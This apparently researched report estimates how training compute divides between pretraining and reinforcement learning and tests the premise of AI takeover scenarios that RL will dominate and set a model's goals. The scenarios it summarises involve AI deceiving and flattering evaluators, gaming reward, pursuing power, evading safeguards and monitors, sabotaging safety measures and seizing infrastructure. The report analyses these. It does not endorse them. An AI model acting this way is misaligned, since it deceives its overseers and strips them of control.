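# Growth of reinforcement-learning compute as a premise of AI takeover scenarios

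## How language models are trained and how the compute is counted

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies train these models in phases. In the first, the model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts it according to how well it did.

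AI takeover scenarios are detailed stories about how AI systems could take control away from humans. Several of them assume that RL on long tasks will grow until it rivals or outweighs the first phase of training, and that an AI's goals will then come from RL and no longer from human text. This assumption combines three claims. The first is about compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training. The second is about how strongly each phase shapes the model, and the third is about the goals the model ends up with. The claim about compute could be true even if the other two are false. It is also the easiest to quantify, provided one knows what is being counted.

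### The phases

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token at every position in a very large body of text. Training uses each error to adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers, also called weights, that determine its output) slightly toward a better prediction. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it has not yet been trained to answer questions or follow instructions.

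Post-training is everything after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples of good answers, followed by RL. Real pipelines have more stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute for AI built Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models. The institute pretrained the models, trained them further on curated data, extended them to longer texts, fine-tuned them on examples of step-by-step reasoning, trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, and only then applied RL.

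A language model with random weights can produce so many different strings of tokens that it would almost never produce one that earns a reward, and RL would have nothing to reinforce. For that reason, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, developers always start RL from a pretrained model. The tendencies and concepts that a model acquires in pretraining make up its pretraining prior, which makes some outcomes of later training more likely than others.

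Two other common terms in arguments about what training does to a model are "disposition" and "persona." A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, whether or not it amounts to a goal, such as a habit of flattering the user. A persona is a character that a model learned to simulate from text. Pretraining text contains many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that chatbot users talk to.

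### One step of reinforcement learning

Shen and colleagues ran RL on small models that solve chess puzzles. The software draws a batch of 256 puzzles, and the model attempts each one eight times. In each attempt, it writes out some possible lines of play and then commits to its moves. A checker compares the moves with the known solution and gives a score of 1 if every move is right and 0 otherwise.

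The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same puzzle. If two of the eight succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The usual version then rescales these differences by their spread. The update changes the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable, with a small penalty for drifting too far from a frozen reference copy of the model. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, and the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. The software then draws the next batch, and in these experiments it repeated the process for 1,000 to 5,000 steps.

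An episode is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the score. Many papers call it a "rollout". *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), an analysis for the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, puts the number of attempts per question anywhere from a few to hundreds. The model has to generate the text of every attempt, which is why the compute used for generation matters so much later in this report.

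The same loop serves different purposes, depending on the task and on who or what does the scoring. In RL from human preferences, people judge answers, and typically a second model learns to predict their judgements and supplies the scores. Developers use this mostly to shape tone and conduct, but it can go wrong. Patel and AJ, for example, partly blame RL with user-preference data for the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

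RL on short, checkable problems does not require a human to judge each attempt. Maths answers can be compared with an answer key, and code can be run against tests. For tasks with no answer key, such as writing or strategy, another language model can grade the attempt against a rubric.

Takeover scenarios rely on a different kind of RL, in which the model trains on long agentic tasks. The model works through many dependent steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, and its score depends mainly on the outcome. Patel and AJ note that tasks in which the model operates a computer often run for several hours, and that the reward gets sparser as the episode gets longer. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, maths and coding tasks came first, and tasks that imitate office work, such as filing reports or manipulating spreadsheets, are now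 a major area of growth.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. The standard estimates require only the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter. Learning from the token costs more. The software must work out how the error would change with each weight, and also how it would change with each layer's inputs, so that it can carry the calculation back to the layer before. Each of those costs another 2. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the resulting rule of thumb, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

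pretraining compute ≈ 6ND

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their parts. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, meaning those a given token passes through.

RL has two bills to pay. Generating a token takes a forward pass, 2N, and training on it takes the usual 6N. *Divergent Paths* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, uses this accounting:

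RL compute ≈ 2N × (tokens generated) + 6N × (tokens trained on)

If the developer trains on everything the model generates, the compute is 8N per token. Shen and colleagues add 2N for running the frozen reference copy, for a total of 10N. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) also arrives at 10N, but its extra 2N is for recomputing the probabilities of the generated tokens before the update. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* uses the pretraining figure of 6N in a rough estimate for one of Microsoft's models. Two careful people who agree on all the facts about a run can therefore produce compute estimates that differ by a factor of 1.7.

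For example, pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters (N = 10¹¹) on ten trillion tokens of text (D = 10¹³) takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If RL then consists of ten million episodes of 20,000 tokens each, the total is 2 × 10¹¹ tokens. At 8N FLOP per token, this takes 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, under 3% of the pretraining compute. The last column of the table gives the RL compute share, which is RL compute divided by the sum of pretraining and RL compute.

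| Episodes | Tokens per episode | Tokens generated | RL compute (FLOP) | RL compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20,000 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10²³ | 2.6% |
| 10 million | 200,000 | 2 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 21% |
| 375 million | 20,000 | 7.5 × 10¹² | 6 × 10²⁴ | 50% |
| 7.5 million | 1,000,000 | 7.5 × 10¹² | 6 × 10²⁴ | 50% |

RL compute equals pretraining compute when 8N times the number of generated tokens equals 6ND. N cancels, so a model of any size reaches parity once it has generated three quarters as many tokens as it processed in pretraining. Parity looks reachable when tasks are long, because fewer attempts are needed. It takes 375 million attempts with 20,000-token episodes but 7.5 million with million-token episodes, which is fewer than in the first row.

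The formulas leave out attention, the operation by which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute per token as the context gets longer, and *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context LLMs* (2025) points out that this compute does not involve the model's parameters, so no multiple of N captures it. The textbook chapter gives the ratio of attention compute to all other compute as the sequence length divided by eight times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). At a width of about 8,000, attention takes as much compute as everything else when the sequence reaches roughly 64,000 tokens. Ordinary pretraining documents are much shorter than that, and a 20,000-token episode takes about 30% more compute than the simple formula gives.

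For a million-token episode, however, the same ratio implies that attention would use about fifteen times as much compute as everything else, or about half that counting only the comparisons with earlier tokens that a language model needs. Parity would then take roughly between half a million and a million episodes, so the last row of the table is too high by about a factor of ten. Developers can reduce the attention computation over long contexts, so the true correction is probably smaller, but the simple formula still understates RL compute for very long tasks.

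Agentic episodes also make compute harder to count, because much of their text comes from tools, such as web pages and file listings. The model doesn't write this text, but reading a token takes a forward pass too. *Divergent Paths* counts both the text the model read and the text it wrote, while *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* counts only generated tokens.

Training also does not always use everything the model generates. The run in *Divergent Paths* dropped every group in which all attempts received the same score. Generation made up 89% of that run's RL compute, compared with a quarter under the 8N rule.

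### Why published shares differ

A developer may report training in FLOP, chip-hours or dollars. RL looks bigger in chip-hours or dollars than in FLOP because it involves generating text, which can leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. The chip company MatX explains that to produce each new token, the hardware has to load the model's parameters and a stored record of all the previous tokens from memory. When the hardware serves many requests at once, it can load the parameters once for all of them, but the stored record grows with every request and every token, so the arithmetic units can end up idle while data loads. Pretraining processes whole sequences in parallel, which keeps the chips much busier.

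Morrison and colleagues measured the effect on Olmo 3, whose RL ran on two sets of chips, one generating episodes and the other training on them. Even after considerable engineering work, generation took about eight times as long as the matching training step, and the training chips sat idle about 75% of the time. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generation accounted for 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to that model. Energy use can differ even when chip-hours are equal. In the RL of the non-reasoning version, the generator and trainer used the same number of chip-hours, but the generator used 4.7 times as much energy.

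Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP to dollars by dividing the FLOP by the speed the chips actually achieve and multiplying the resulting hours by a rental price. The achieved speed is the chip's peak speed times its utilization, which is uncertain. They assume a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining. For RL they give 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. In the first row of the table, RL's share of compute is 2.6%. Using the geometric midpoint of each range, RL's share of the cost for the same model and training is about 6% with the main-text range and about 16% with the appendix range.

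Converting hardware time into operations is just as uncertain. Nvidia disclosed that RL for one of its Llama-Nemotron models took 140,000 chip-hours. Epoch AI converted this into about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 30% utilization, but warned that the rate for RL could be different. At Denain and Wu's 5% to 20% utilization, the same hours come to between 2.5 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations where the details allow, according to *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models. The database also lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so its headline total for a model may leave out post-training.

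Most published compute figures cover only the final run, which produced the released model, and omit the experiments and failures before it. In the Olmo 3 project, that earlier work took 82% of all chip-hours, excluding the generation of training data. It took 68.5% of the chip-hours for pretraining and 91% to 93% of those for RL. Including it multiplies the pretraining figure by about three and the RL figure by eleven to fourteen, which raises RL roughly fourfold relative to pretraining. These figures come from one research institute's project, and a company that reuses a settled RL recipe might see a smaller effect.

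A published table of training compute can count different stages in different ways. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists chip-hours for each stage and states that it excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations (experiments that remove one ingredient to see what it contributed). But its long-context training entry includes cluster startup and fault recovery time, while its RL entry covers only the released run. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives durations in calendar days, about 47 for pretraining and 9 for post-training, which are hard to compare when the number of chips changes during training.

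The compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, is even harder to classify. The Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million chip-hours to generate this data, on slower chips than those used for training, and Morrison and colleagues list these hours separately. Some of the output was used for fine-tuning, and some of the work filtered out RL problems that were too easy. This compute could reasonably be counted as RL, as post-training in general, or as neither.

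Distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from a larger teacher, also complicates the compute count. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* examines a version in which the student generates text and the teacher evaluates each token, using 2 FLOP per teacher parameter. A teacher ten times the student's size triples the total compute. More often, the student trains on text the teacher has already produced. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning from that of OpenAI's o3-mini. Both teachers had themselves been trained with RL, but the students' compute figures include none of that training. A very small RL compute figure for a distilled model is therefore weak evidence of how much RL contributed to its behavior.

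## What takeover scenarios assume about reinforcement learning

Takeover scenarios differ in how much RL they assume. The older arguments need RL to shape a model's final behavior, but could hold even if RL used a small part of the compute. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story published in April 2025, comes with a schedule in which pretraining falls to a twentieth of training compute. Evidence against that schedule would barely weaken the older arguments.

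### RL as the finishing stage

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Ajeya Cotra, 2022) describes a fictional company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do everything a human scientist could do from a computer. Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, then to imitate what a person would do at the keyboard, perhaps using screen recordings of Magma's own staff. Finally, it uses RL to train Alex on a wide range of tasks, such as maths puzzles, strategy games, software and business advice. Much of the reward is based on human judgement, though evaluators may defer to an automatic measure such as a game score.

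Cotra assumes that Magma keeps trying to build the most powerful model it can, that this training method is enough to produce one, and that the company takes only the obvious safety precautions. She expects the model, Alex, to understand its own training very well, including what its evaluators believe and where they go wrong. If evaluators hold a false belief, Alex earns more reward by agreeing with them than by correcting them. It can also flatter them or focus on the parts of a job they can check. A model that generally behaves well but uses these opportunities will earn more reward than one that is always honest. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game."

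In Cotra's scenario, the damage is limited while humans watch closely. The company, Magma, then puts huge numbers of copies of its model to work on research, and people soon lose track of what the copies are doing. At that point, Cotra argues, the copies would get the most reward by seizing control of whatever determines it.

Cotra doesn't say how compute is split between the training stages, and her argument doesn't depend on the split. She ranks two strategies by reward, and the ranking is the same whether RL uses 2% of the compute or 90%. But the ranking changes the model's weights only if RL runs long enough and includes enough cases where the model tries deception and gets more reward for it.

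Some people have suggested to Cotra that training might settle on an honest strategy and stay there. She replies that it would be dangerous to bet on a training process strong enough to produce such a capable model yet too weak to find a strategy that reliably earns more reward. Her argument is stronger if a large amount of RL produces most of the capability, though she doesn't assume this. If prediction supplies most of it and a short stretch of RL follows, the model could be very capable without having been pushed far toward reward. In her scenario, the company Magma also keeps training its model Alex on the results of Alex's research after deployment, so the amount of RL continues to grow.

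Cotra also considers that Alex might end up caring about something other than reward. Its motives might grow out of drives that raised its scores early in training, much as human desires grew out of evolution without being desires for genetic fitness. She argues that almost any such motives would be easier to satisfy with humans out of the way. A drive to help people would have earned reward early on, but so would curiosity or a drive to finish tasks quickly. She thinks which drive prevails probably depends on the biases of neural networks and their training, and that these biases are unlikely to work in our favor. A strong pretraining prior toward decent human characters would be a bias that does, so her conclusion is easier to challenge here than in the argument about reward.

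Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, start from a similar setup of pretraining followed by RL from human feedback on many computer tasks. Their argument doesn't depend on a compute ratio either. They expect a model to learn goals that consistently correlate with reward, including unwanted ones. For example, many real tasks require resources, so RL might keep reinforcing a goal of acquiring them.

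Ngo and colleagues worry most about broad goals, which apply over long periods and in unfamiliar situations. They think these will most likely arise when a model generalizes beyond its fine-tuning tasks using concepts it already represents well. Their example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English and also followed them in French. If generalization doesn't get that far, training directly on long tasks could also produce broad goals. On this account, RL selects the goals, but many of the concepts they are built from could come from pretraining.

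### The compute schedule in AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through a series of models called Agent-0 to Agent-4. Agent-0 takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, fifty times the story's figure for GPT-4. Romeo Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, estimated how a leading AI company would divide its compute among training, research and customers. These are his figures for training runs and for synthetic data:

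| Period | Training runs, share of all compute | Pretraining, share of training runs | Post-training, share of training runs | Synthetic data, share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 2025 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 2026 | 40% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Early 2027 (Q1) | 30% | 10% | 90% | 27% |
| Q2 2027 | 27% | 8% | 92% | 23% |
| Q3 2027 | 22% | 5% | 95% | 22% |
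| Late 2027 (Q4) | 20% | 5% | 95% | 22% |

Dean modeled the 2024 row on OpenAI. He supposed that it used 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time, for four months of pretraining and the same number for two and a half months of RL, which gives 62% for pretraining and 38% for RL. Together, these would use only about half the chip time that the table assigns to training in 2024, so the split is rough even for a year that had already ended.

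Dean calls this part of the supplement a "best guess", as distinct from the informed forecast he gives for chip production. He also writes that the usage figures depend heavily on the scenario's rapid progress. The schedule therefore describes what OpenBrain would do if the scenario came true, and can't be used as evidence that the scenario is likely.

The biggest change comes at the start of 2027, when post-training jumps from 60% to 90% of training compute, mostly because the company stops pretraining new large models. Dean expects it to continue post-training its big 2026 model that year instead. Pretraining falls from 16% to 3% of the company's total compute, while post-training rises only from 24% to 27%. If pretraining had stayed at 16%, post-training would have made up 63% of the two combined, about the same as the year before.

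Post-training's share of all the compute behind a model can be below 95% even if it reaches 95% in a single quarter, because the model keeps the weights it got from pretraining in earlier periods. Dean puts the company's total compute at 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2026, and Dean's quarterly figures for 2027 add up to about 1.15 × 10²⁹. If one line of models received all the training compute from both years, it would get about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining and 3.5 × 10²⁸ of post-training, so post-training would be 81% of the total. Dean also expects the best model to shrink from about ten trillion parameters to two trillion during 2027, partly through distillation. That makes it even harder to say how much pretraining lies behind the final model.

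The table doesn't give RL compute share as defined earlier, either. Dean divides up chip time, and RL tends to perform fewer operations per chip-hour. At the midpoints of the utilization ranges that Denain and Wu assume in their main text, 60% of chip time in 2026 would be only about 40% of operations. The post-training column also includes supervised fine-tuning, although Dean describes the 2024 portion as based on RL.

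Dean expects much synthetic data to come from models that generate many candidate solutions, with a grader keeping the good ones for post-training. This closely resembles how RL generates episodes, but he counts it separately. Counting all synthetic data as post-training would cut pretraining's share in 2024 from 60% to 40%, and post-training would already be ahead in the first row.

Depending on these choices, post-training overtakes pretraining as early as 2024 or as late as the start of 2027. By the end of 2027 the choices make little difference, because even with the lower utilization for RL, 95% of chip time is about 89% of the operations.

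### From compute to goals

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, connected the schedule to the AI's behavior in 2026. He wrote that, in the story, RL and agency training start to have a significant effect as their compute comes to "eclipse" the compute spent on pretraining. This describes the plot but does not explain why the ratio of RL and agency training compute to pretraining compute should matter.

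One possible reason appears in another supplement to the scenario. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers the argument that an AI with any aim other than reward will sometimes score lower than one that seeks reward, so training will keep pushing it toward reward. One objection he lists is that training has a finite number of steps, so if reward rarely conflicts with the AI's existing aims, the push may be too weak to matter. More RL would mean more steps and more of these conflicts. But this mechanism depends on the absolute amount of RL, so its effect need not change sharply when RL compute passes pretraining compute.

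In the supplement, Agent-3's training tasks include video games, synthetic maths and coding problems, computer use, and logs of earlier versions doing AI research. Automated checks and other AIs provide nearly all the scores. OpenBrain also trains Agent-3 to follow a written specification of how it should behave, but the specification often has little to do with the computing and research tasks.

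Agent-3 can work on its own for weeks, but it trains mostly on much shorter tasks, with only a tiny portion of week-long ones. Kokotajlo assumes that this training generalizes to longer tasks. The idea that goals come from RL on long agentic tasks therefore doesn't quite fit Agent-3, although its successor, Agent-4, trains mostly on long tasks. A small number of long tasks can still use a lot of compute. If 1% of episodes run to a million tokens and the others to 20,000, the long ones produce about a third of all the tokens.

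Relying on generalization also makes pretraining relevant again. Kokotajlo points out that reward doesn't constrain what an AI does in situations unlike those it trained on. Its behavior there depends on a prior, meaning the tendencies that the network and the training process favor. In a language model, pretraining has already done much to shape those tendencies.

Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in Agent-3's behavior. The estimates can add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several goals. Kokotajlo gave a 70% chance to a distorted version of what the developers wanted. He gave 50% each to reward, or something close to it, and to proxy goals, which are goals that correlated with high scores in training but differ from what the developers wanted. One colleague gave 5% to reward and 80% to proxy goals, and the other gave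 20% and 50%.

All three put at least 50% on a catch-all category of other goals, and one put 90% on it. The category includes goals that the model absorbs from science fiction and other writing about how AIs behave, but also quite different ones, such as goals it reaches through moral reasoning. Kokotajlo calls it an open question whether later RL would remove what a model picked up from such texts. The scenario depicts one outcome, in which RL distorts the developers' specification in Agent-3 and leaves Agent-4 with proxy goals and a drive for things like knowledge and power. Its authors consider this one of several plausible results, which is a weaker position than the story suggests when read alone.

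### Stories with other ways of changing the model

*A continual learning misalignment story* (2026) is a scenario in the style of *AI 2027*. Its author wrote it in a day and does not consider it an accurate forecast. In the scenario, a company develops a method, which is RL in a broad sense, for models to learn from their own work. After attempting a task, a model scores the parts of its own output and reasoning, then updates its weights to improve at the steps that mattered most.

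Until January 2029, the company in the story spends the vast majority of its training compute on pretraining, fine-tuning and standard RL. It then moves about half to self-directed learning. This involves running the models to practice and judge, so training compute starts to become harder to distinguish from ordinary internal use. Over the next six months, the models' drives become more warped. For instance, a drive not to behave badly turns into a drive to avoid anything that would immediately make humans unhappy.

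The effect of the compute share is hard to separate from everything else that changes in the story. In January 2027, when the method was still experimental, one test model tried to get more compute than its task required and to shut down running jobs. By the time self-directed learning takes up half the compute, the models have also learned to score their own work in ways that don't alert the humans. Control over the scoring could do as much harm as the larger share. In July 2029 the models still have the preference for a consistent conversational tone that they had in 2026, which looks like a leftover from learning to predict text.

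In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI called Sable. The book's website presents the story as an example of how AI is liable to end up with weird and unintended preferences. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes to a video retelling, collects passages about how Sable works. Its developer, Galvanic, runs it on maths problems for sixteen hours across 200,000 chips. Sable has a long-term memory and does most of its reasoning in vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of words. As it accumulates thoughts about how to think, it starts thinking in what amounts to a different language, and a safeguard that worked on earlier models fails.

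That change comes from Sable's own accumulated thoughts, before Galvanic's next round of training. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it the next day on its answers to the problems. It repeats the thoughts it wants future copies to have, so that training will reinforce them. Over the sixteen hours it produces more than a trillion vectors. If each vector took as much compute as a token and Galvanic trained on all of them, this would be about 12% of the combined pretraining and RL compute for a model pretrained on ten trillion tokens. The plot could therefore work with much less compute for RL than for pretraining. AI in Context's version has the AI reason in ordinary tokens and fine-tune its own weights, to make the point that such a scenario may not need a major breakthrough in how models are built.

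In Clymer (2025), *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, a superintelligent system called U3 covertly takes control of its creators' infrastructure, sabotages safety measures and spreads to rival nations. These steps require great ability and goals that conflict with human interests, but they could unfold the same way whatever mix of pretraining and RL produced that ability and those goals.

### Three separate claims

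*AI 2027* comes closest to the full premise, but even there the parts of the premise are not equally well established, and each needs its own evidence. Dean's figures concern compute, Kokotajlo's comment links compute to influence, and the choice of goals is one guess among several.

**The compute claim** is that RL compute will rival or exceed pretraining compute. Testing it requires specifying whether compute is measured in operations or chip time, and whether it covers a single model or everything a company trains in some period. Records of training runs from 2024 to 2026 can then show how much RL compute has grown relative to pretraining compute.

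**The influence claim** is that a larger share of compute gives RL a larger influence on the model's dispositions. But a developer can use a great deal of compute on episodes from which the model learns nothing, because they all receive the same score. A small amount of RL can also have a large effect, which may be enough for Cotra's argument. The most direct test would be to give copies of one base model different amounts of RL and compare how they behave outside the training tasks. Better scores on the training tasks would mainly show that the model had become more capable.

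**The goals claim** is that this influence produces goals foreign to the personas the model learned in pretraining. RL could have a strong influence without doing so, for example by making the model a more consistent version of the helpful Assistant. Bad behavior is weak evidence for the claim, because human writing is full of people who lie to their bosses and grab power, and a model that does the same may be drawing on one of those personas. Kokotajlo gives a better example of what a foreign goal might look like, one that few people, real or fictional, have. An AI that has played thousands of video games might come to want any visible score to go up. If someone added a score counter to its office chat program, it would neglect its work to raise the number.

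Takeover could still happen if the goals claim is false. An AI that had learned from science fiction to act like a rebellious machine would have gotten its goals from human text, and could be just as dangerous.

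## How much compute went into reinforcement learning from 2024 to 2026

The largest AI companies disclose very little about how they divide training compute between pretraining and RL. Most public information comes from Chinese technical reports, outside estimates, and a few company statements that compare the two without giving numbers. RL compute has grown quickly from almost nothing, but by most of the figures that outsiders can check, it is still far below pretraining compute.

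The ratios in this section are RL compute divided by pretraining compute. Where a source doesn't report RL compute separately, the ratio uses post-training compute instead. A ratio of 100% means the two amounts are equal, which is an RL compute share of 50%.

### The first reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through RL to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, the full version that December, and o3 in April 2025. It hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train either model. During the livestream for o3's release, it showed a chart that plotted scores on AIME, a difficult maths competition, against training compute. The chart put o3 at ten times the compute of o1.

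The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis counted. Epoch AI thinks it was almost certainly RL compute alone. The chart shows the earliest version of o1 scoring around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if that were all the compute used to train it.

OpenAI did not give a starting point for its tenfold rise in a few months, so Epoch AI turned to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025 with scores similar to o1's. DeepSeek built R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for pretraining V3, 119,000 for extending it to longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, pretraining cost about $5.3 million and post-training $10,000, or 0.2% as much.

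Ege Erdil estimated in Epoch AI's newsletter that the RL for R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, generated about two trillion tokens and cost around $1 million. That is roughly 20% of V3's pretraining compute. The estimate is consistent with this report's earlier formula of 8 FLOP per parameter per token, which gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for two trillion tokens and V3's 37 billion active parameters.

The dollar figure is less certain, since it holds only if RL used the chips as efficiently as pretraining did, at about 35% of their peak speed. At the 5% to 20% that Denain and Wu assume for RL, the same operations would have cost between $1.7 million and $6.7 million, and the top of that range is more than V3's pretraining cost.

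In September 2025, DeepSeek reported a much lower total of about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. This includes R1-Zero, an earlier model trained with RL directly on the base model, and a small amount for producing fine-tuning data. The total is 5.5% of V3's pretraining in chip-hours, but only 0.8% to 3% in operations if utilization was 5% to 20%. Even at pretraining's efficiency, 147,000 chip-hours would be enough for less than a third of the two trillion tokens in Erdil's estimate.

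If o1 used as much RL compute as Erdil estimated for R1, o3 used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If o1 used as much as DeepSeek reported for R1, o3 used between 3 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI puts the largest training runs of the time above 10²⁶ FLOP, so either way RL used a small part of the compute a leading company had available. Both estimates are uncertain because o1 may have been a bigger model than R1, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how efficiently it trained.

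Two other models from 2025 used even less. Epoch AI puts the RL for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra at under 1% of the compute used to pretrain the original base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, it calculates 90 steps of 64 problems with eight attempts each. It guesses 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives about 460 million tokens and less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. These figures exclude the RL used to train the stronger models whose output both models learned from.

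Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same early stage in a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes. He wrote that every company was still spending little on this kind of RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly to raise their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. He presumably knew Anthropic's spending well and could only guess at other companies'.

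### From Grok 4 to Composer 1.5

Six months later, in July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 and made the first public claim that RL had been run at the scale of pretraining. If this is accurate, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute rose from a few percent to about 100% within a year of o1. But xAI gave no count of operations or chip-hours, and "scale" could refer to either. If the chip-hours were equal, RL performed less than half as many operations as pretraining at the utilization rates that Denain and Wu assume.

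DeepSeek reported far more modest figures. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published that December, puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost, and elsewhere gives the same figure for the RL budget alone. If "pretraining cost" means V3's original run, the budget was at least about $530,000, or 80% more than DeepSeek reported for R1, which was released eleven months earlier. That growth is far slower than tenfold every few months. The true share could be well above 10%, though "more than 10%" would be an unusual way to describe 50%.

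DeepSeek's training method makes the figure hard to interpret. The company first used RL to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and search. It then used those models to generate training data for the final model, which went through thousands more steps of RL. DeepSeek does not specify whether the 10% includes the RL used to train the specialists. If it doesn't, developing V3.2 took more RL than the figure suggests.

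The clearest claim that RL has overtaken pretraining comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. It said in early 2026 that post-training its coding model, Composer 1.5, had used more compute than pretraining the base model. The comparison is a poor guide to frontier models because a company that starts from an existing base model can choose a small one. An RL run that used as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would match the pretraining compute of a model built on V3, but it would use only about 3% as much as a 10²⁶ FLOP pretraining run.

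Cursor also has unusual reasons to spend its compute this way. It needs a model that is good at one thing, and programming is among the easiest subjects to score automatically. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a follow-up to their earlier work for SemiAnalysis, point out that user data lets a company like Cursor post-train a competitive model without the resources of a large lab. Composer 1.5 shows that a company can usefully spend more compute on post-training than was spent on training the base model, but a company with a much larger base model might not do the same.

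### MiMo-V2.6

*MiMo-V2.6* (September 2026), from the phone maker Xiaomi, gives the most detailed recent account of RL spending. It reports that Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger model, Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller one, Flash. Generating attempts took 43.8% of Pro's RL cost, and training on them took 43.5%. The remaining 12.7% went to graders, which are other models that inspect the attempts and compare their quality. The standard formula for RL compute does not include grading.

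Xiaomi doesn't give the cost of pretraining, but it gives enough information for an estimate. Pro has 42 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Flash has 15 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 48 trillion tokens, or 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Xiaomi paid as much per operation as DeepSeek did for V3, pretraining cost about $12 million for Pro and $7 million for Flash. RL would then have cost about 21% as much as pretraining for Pro and 13% for Flash.

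Counting tokens gives a very different answer. Each RL step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 episodes, and between 2.7 and 3.7 billion training tokens. Xiaomi charts 30 steps, which would total roughly 100 billion tokens if they were the whole run. For Pro, RL would need 22.5 trillion tokens to match pretraining compute, three quarters of the 30 trillion used in pretraining. By this count, RL used about 0.4% as much compute as pretraining for Pro and 0.3% for Flash.

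RL for Pro was a fifth of pretraining measured in dollars, but less than a two-hundredth measured in operations. This gap of about fifty times is too large for one simple explanation. The token count leaves out the graders and the groups of attempts that Xiaomi discarded because every attempt in the group passed or every one failed. It also leaves out attention, which takes more compute in long episodes, although Xiaomi's design reduces this by having most layers attend only to nearby text. The rest of the gap presumably comes from chips that ran slowly or sat idle, unless the run had more steps than the chart shows. The true ratio in operations probably lies between the two estimates.

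Both estimates also leave out a stage between pretraining and RL that Xiaomi calls mid-training. In this stage, the model learns to predict text that includes many recordings of AI agents doing tasks. Xiaomi doesn't say how many tokens it used for this stage. Counting it as pretraining would lower the ratios, but its content resembles what the model later does in RL.

The number of steps is a bad measure of how much RL a model received. Phi-4-reasoning trained for 90 RL steps and MiMo for 30, but MiMo's steps were so much larger that it trained on about 16 times as many episodes and 200 times as many tokens.

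### OpenAI, Google and pretraining in 2026

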